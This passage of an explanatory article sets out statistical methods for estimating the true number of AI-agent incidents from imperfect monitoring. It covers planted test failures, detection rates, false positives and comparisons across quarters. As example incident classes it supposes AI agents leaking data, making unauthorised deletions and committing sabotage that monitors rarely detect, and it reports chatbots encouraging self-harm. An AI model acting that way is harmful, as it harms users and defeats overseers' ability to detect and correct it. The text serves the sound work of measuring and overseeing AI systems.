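An overconfident expert can distort the estimate more than a small planted set can. If the expert had insisted that the ratio was exactly one, the interval would have been 13 to 26, which looks precise but excludes the 34 incidents that a ratio of 0.5 implies.

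These intervals are for the number of incidents that actually happened. A company that wants to predict future quarters needs the underlying rate instead. With detection at exactly 35%, the interval is 19 to 58 for the expected number per quarter and 22 to 53 for the actual number. The interval for the actual number is narrower because 12 of the incidents are certain. Wolpert says the interval for the actual number is wider, which is true when earlier data have already established the rate precisely.

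### When the count is zero

When a company confirms no incidents, dividing by the detection probability doesn't give a useful estimate, because the result is always zero. The company can still calculate an upper limit. If the detection probability is p, there is a 5% chance of detecting nothing when the expected number of incidents is 3/p. That limit is about 4 incidents for a detection probability of 70% and 9 for one of 35%. *Evidence of Absence software* (Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that makes this kind of calculation for wind farms, giving the largest credible number of deaths when searchers find few carcasses or none.

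The limit is only as reliable as the evidence that the search works. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A gate that finds none of 23 known defects might have a detection probability of zero, in which case 3/p has no upper bound and a report of no failures is no evidence of how many there are.

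Failures went unreported partly because the gate responded only to crashes and fixed checks. The language model that judged the conversations often did notice a problem, and in a later set it noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those notes became a reported failure. Scoring planted cases on the model's notes would have given a much higher detection rate than scoring them on the gate's reports.

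### A separate correction for each class

The pipeline's 70% detection rate may hide large differences between classes of failure. Suppose the company planted 25 data leaks and found 23 (92%), and planted 25 unauthorised deletions and found 12 (48%). If the 12 real incidents are 3 leaks and 9 deletions, and the ratio is one for both classes, the estimate is 3/0.92 + 9/0.48, or about 22. If the incidents are 9 leaks and 3 deletions, the estimate is about 16. The pooled correction gives about 17 in both cases.

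The detectability ratio may also differ between classes, so the expert should give a distribution for each. A planted password leak might look much like a real one, while a real deletion might be far better hidden than an imitation. An expert who is too optimistic about one ratio is probably too optimistic about the others. Drawing the ratios independently when combining the classes would let those errors cancel and make the interval for the total too narrow.

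Groups of people also differ in how often they report failures. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) shows that inferring each group's true rate of harm from its reports requires estimating or assuming how often the group reports real harms and false ones. If business customers complain about most failures and private users about few, a company should not correct both counts with one average reporting rate.

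The pooled rate is most misleading for a severe class of failure that nobody planted. Suppose the company confirmed no cases of deliberate sabotage and applies the pooled 70% detection rate to that zero. The upper limit is then about 4 cases, but it should be 60 if the pipeline detects only 5% of sabotage. The pooled rate comes from leaks and deletions, which provide no evidence about sabotage, and using it would make the company look safer in the class it knows least about. The company should report the zero without correcting it and state that it has no detection rate for sabotage. If it wants a range anyway, it should show the result for several detection probabilities, including very low ones.

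The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used language models to sort 6,639 real AI incidents from public databases into 20 categories, then adjusted each category's count for the classifier's errors. They modeled the error rates with beta distributions and the counts with a negative binomial distribution. For three categories, they could not estimate how many incidents the classifier missed, so they ranked those categories by expert vote alone.

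One part of the study's collection, 342 news-based reports of harm, had no measured detection rate for 16 of the 20 categories, so the study used a prior with an average of about 1%. A detection rate of 1% implies about 100 incidents for each one found, so an estimate that relies on it depends almost entirely on the prior. The resulting uncertainty was so large that many categories could have held any of ten or more places in the ranking. The correction also covers only incidents already in the databases, so it can't account for those that nobody reported.

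### False positives in the confirmed count

The estimate of 34 incidents assumes that all 12 confirmed incidents were real. If a careful second review finds that 3 of them were not, the company should divide 9 rather than 12 by the 35% detection rate, which lowers the estimate to 26. Each false positive adds nearly three to the estimate, because dividing by a low detection rate magnifies false positives as well as real incidents.

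The general formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, appears in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If f is the share of harmless sessions that the pipeline wrongly confirms as incidents, then

true share = (confirmed share − f) / (p − f).

With 12 confirmed incidents per million sessions, f at 3 per million and p at 35%, this again gives about 26 per million. But when incidents are rare, f is nearly impossible to measure directly. If the pipeline confirms none of 1,000 harmless sessions as incidents, f could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false positives per million sessions, which is far more than the 12 confirmed incidents. Rechecking the 12 is much easier. The planted cases that the pipeline found should go through the same recheck, because a stricter reviewer will also reject some real incidents.

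Corrections based on very few labelled cases can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to films that language models had recommended from a catalogue. One of the error rates was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected percentages fell below zero.

Zhang and colleagues show how missed failures and false positives together affect the corrected estimate. If a gate reports failures in 10% of cases and detects 18% to 22% of real ones, the true failure rate is between 45% and 56% when there are no false positives. If the gate also wrongly flags 5% of good cases, the range drops to 29% to 38%. They call these figures illustrative because they had not measured the false-positive rate, and because their detection rate is the share of recurring problems found, whereas the formula needs the share of individual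 failures detected.

Lambros and Wilson found that only 13% of the incidents their classifier assigned to one category belonged there, compared with 93% in the best categories. Correcting for these false positives should lower the count unless the classifier also missed many incidents. But they describe large upward corrections for such categories, and seem to confuse false positives with missed incidents.

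### Comparing one period with another

Many readers of an incident report mainly want to know whether things are getting worse. If the detection probability p has not changed between two periods, they can compare the raw counts, adjusted for the number of sessions, because p cancels. The ratio between the detection rates for planted and real cases also cancels, so the comparison can be sound even if both estimated totals are wrong.

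But detection often changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. If the company in the example raises its detection probability from 35% to 52.5%, its average count will rise from 12 to 18 even if the number of incidents stays the same.

Using a detection rate measured on another system can be worse than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language model to mark two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but the uncorrected marks made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The marker was much better at judging the second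 model's answers, and the correction magnified that difference. A company that replaces its agents should therefore measure its monitor's detection rate again before comparing incident counts between quarters.

Corrected counts also vary more than true counts. Under the Poisson model, a true count that averages 34 has a standard deviation of about 6, but dividing a detected count that averages 12 by a detection rate of 0.35 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 10. Anyone who feeds corrected counts into a forecasting model as if they were observations will mistake some of this noise for real change. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) treats dividing an epidemic's case counts by the reporting probability as a naive correction, even when that probability is exactly right, and instead includes the random under-reporting in the model.

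Mengesha and colleagues test how this kind of uncertainty affects a conclusion about AI incidents. They estimate that American users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm, the measure of exposure, rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell by nearly half. The researchers then allowed the harm figures to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. In 59% of the simulated cases, use grew while the harmful share fell. Both grew in 10%, and 32% were too close to classify. The researchers recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

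### What to state beside a corrected count

Fiedler recommends that reports name the correction they use, give the measured error rates with intervals, state which sources of uncertainty those intervals include, and make weaker claims when the measurements are poor. For a corrected incident count, a report should give:

- the uncorrected count, the definition of an incident, the dates and the number of sessions;
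- the number of planted cases and how many the pipeline found, for each class, with the stage at which they entered;
- the versions of the agent and monitor in the test, and any changes since;
- the distribution for the detectability ratio, who supplied it and on what evidence;
- the number of confirmed incidents that somebody rechecked, and how many were false positives;
- the corrected count with its interval, and the result for other plausible ratios;
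- every class with no planted cases, left uncorrected.

In the example, the company might write: "We confirmed 12 incidents in a million sessions. Our pipeline found 35 of 50 planted failures. If real incidents are as easy to find as planted ones, there were between 13 and 26. Our reviewers think real ones are about half as easy to find, which gives an estimate of 35 and a range of 16 to 83. We planted no cases of sabotage, so we can't estimate how many we missed."
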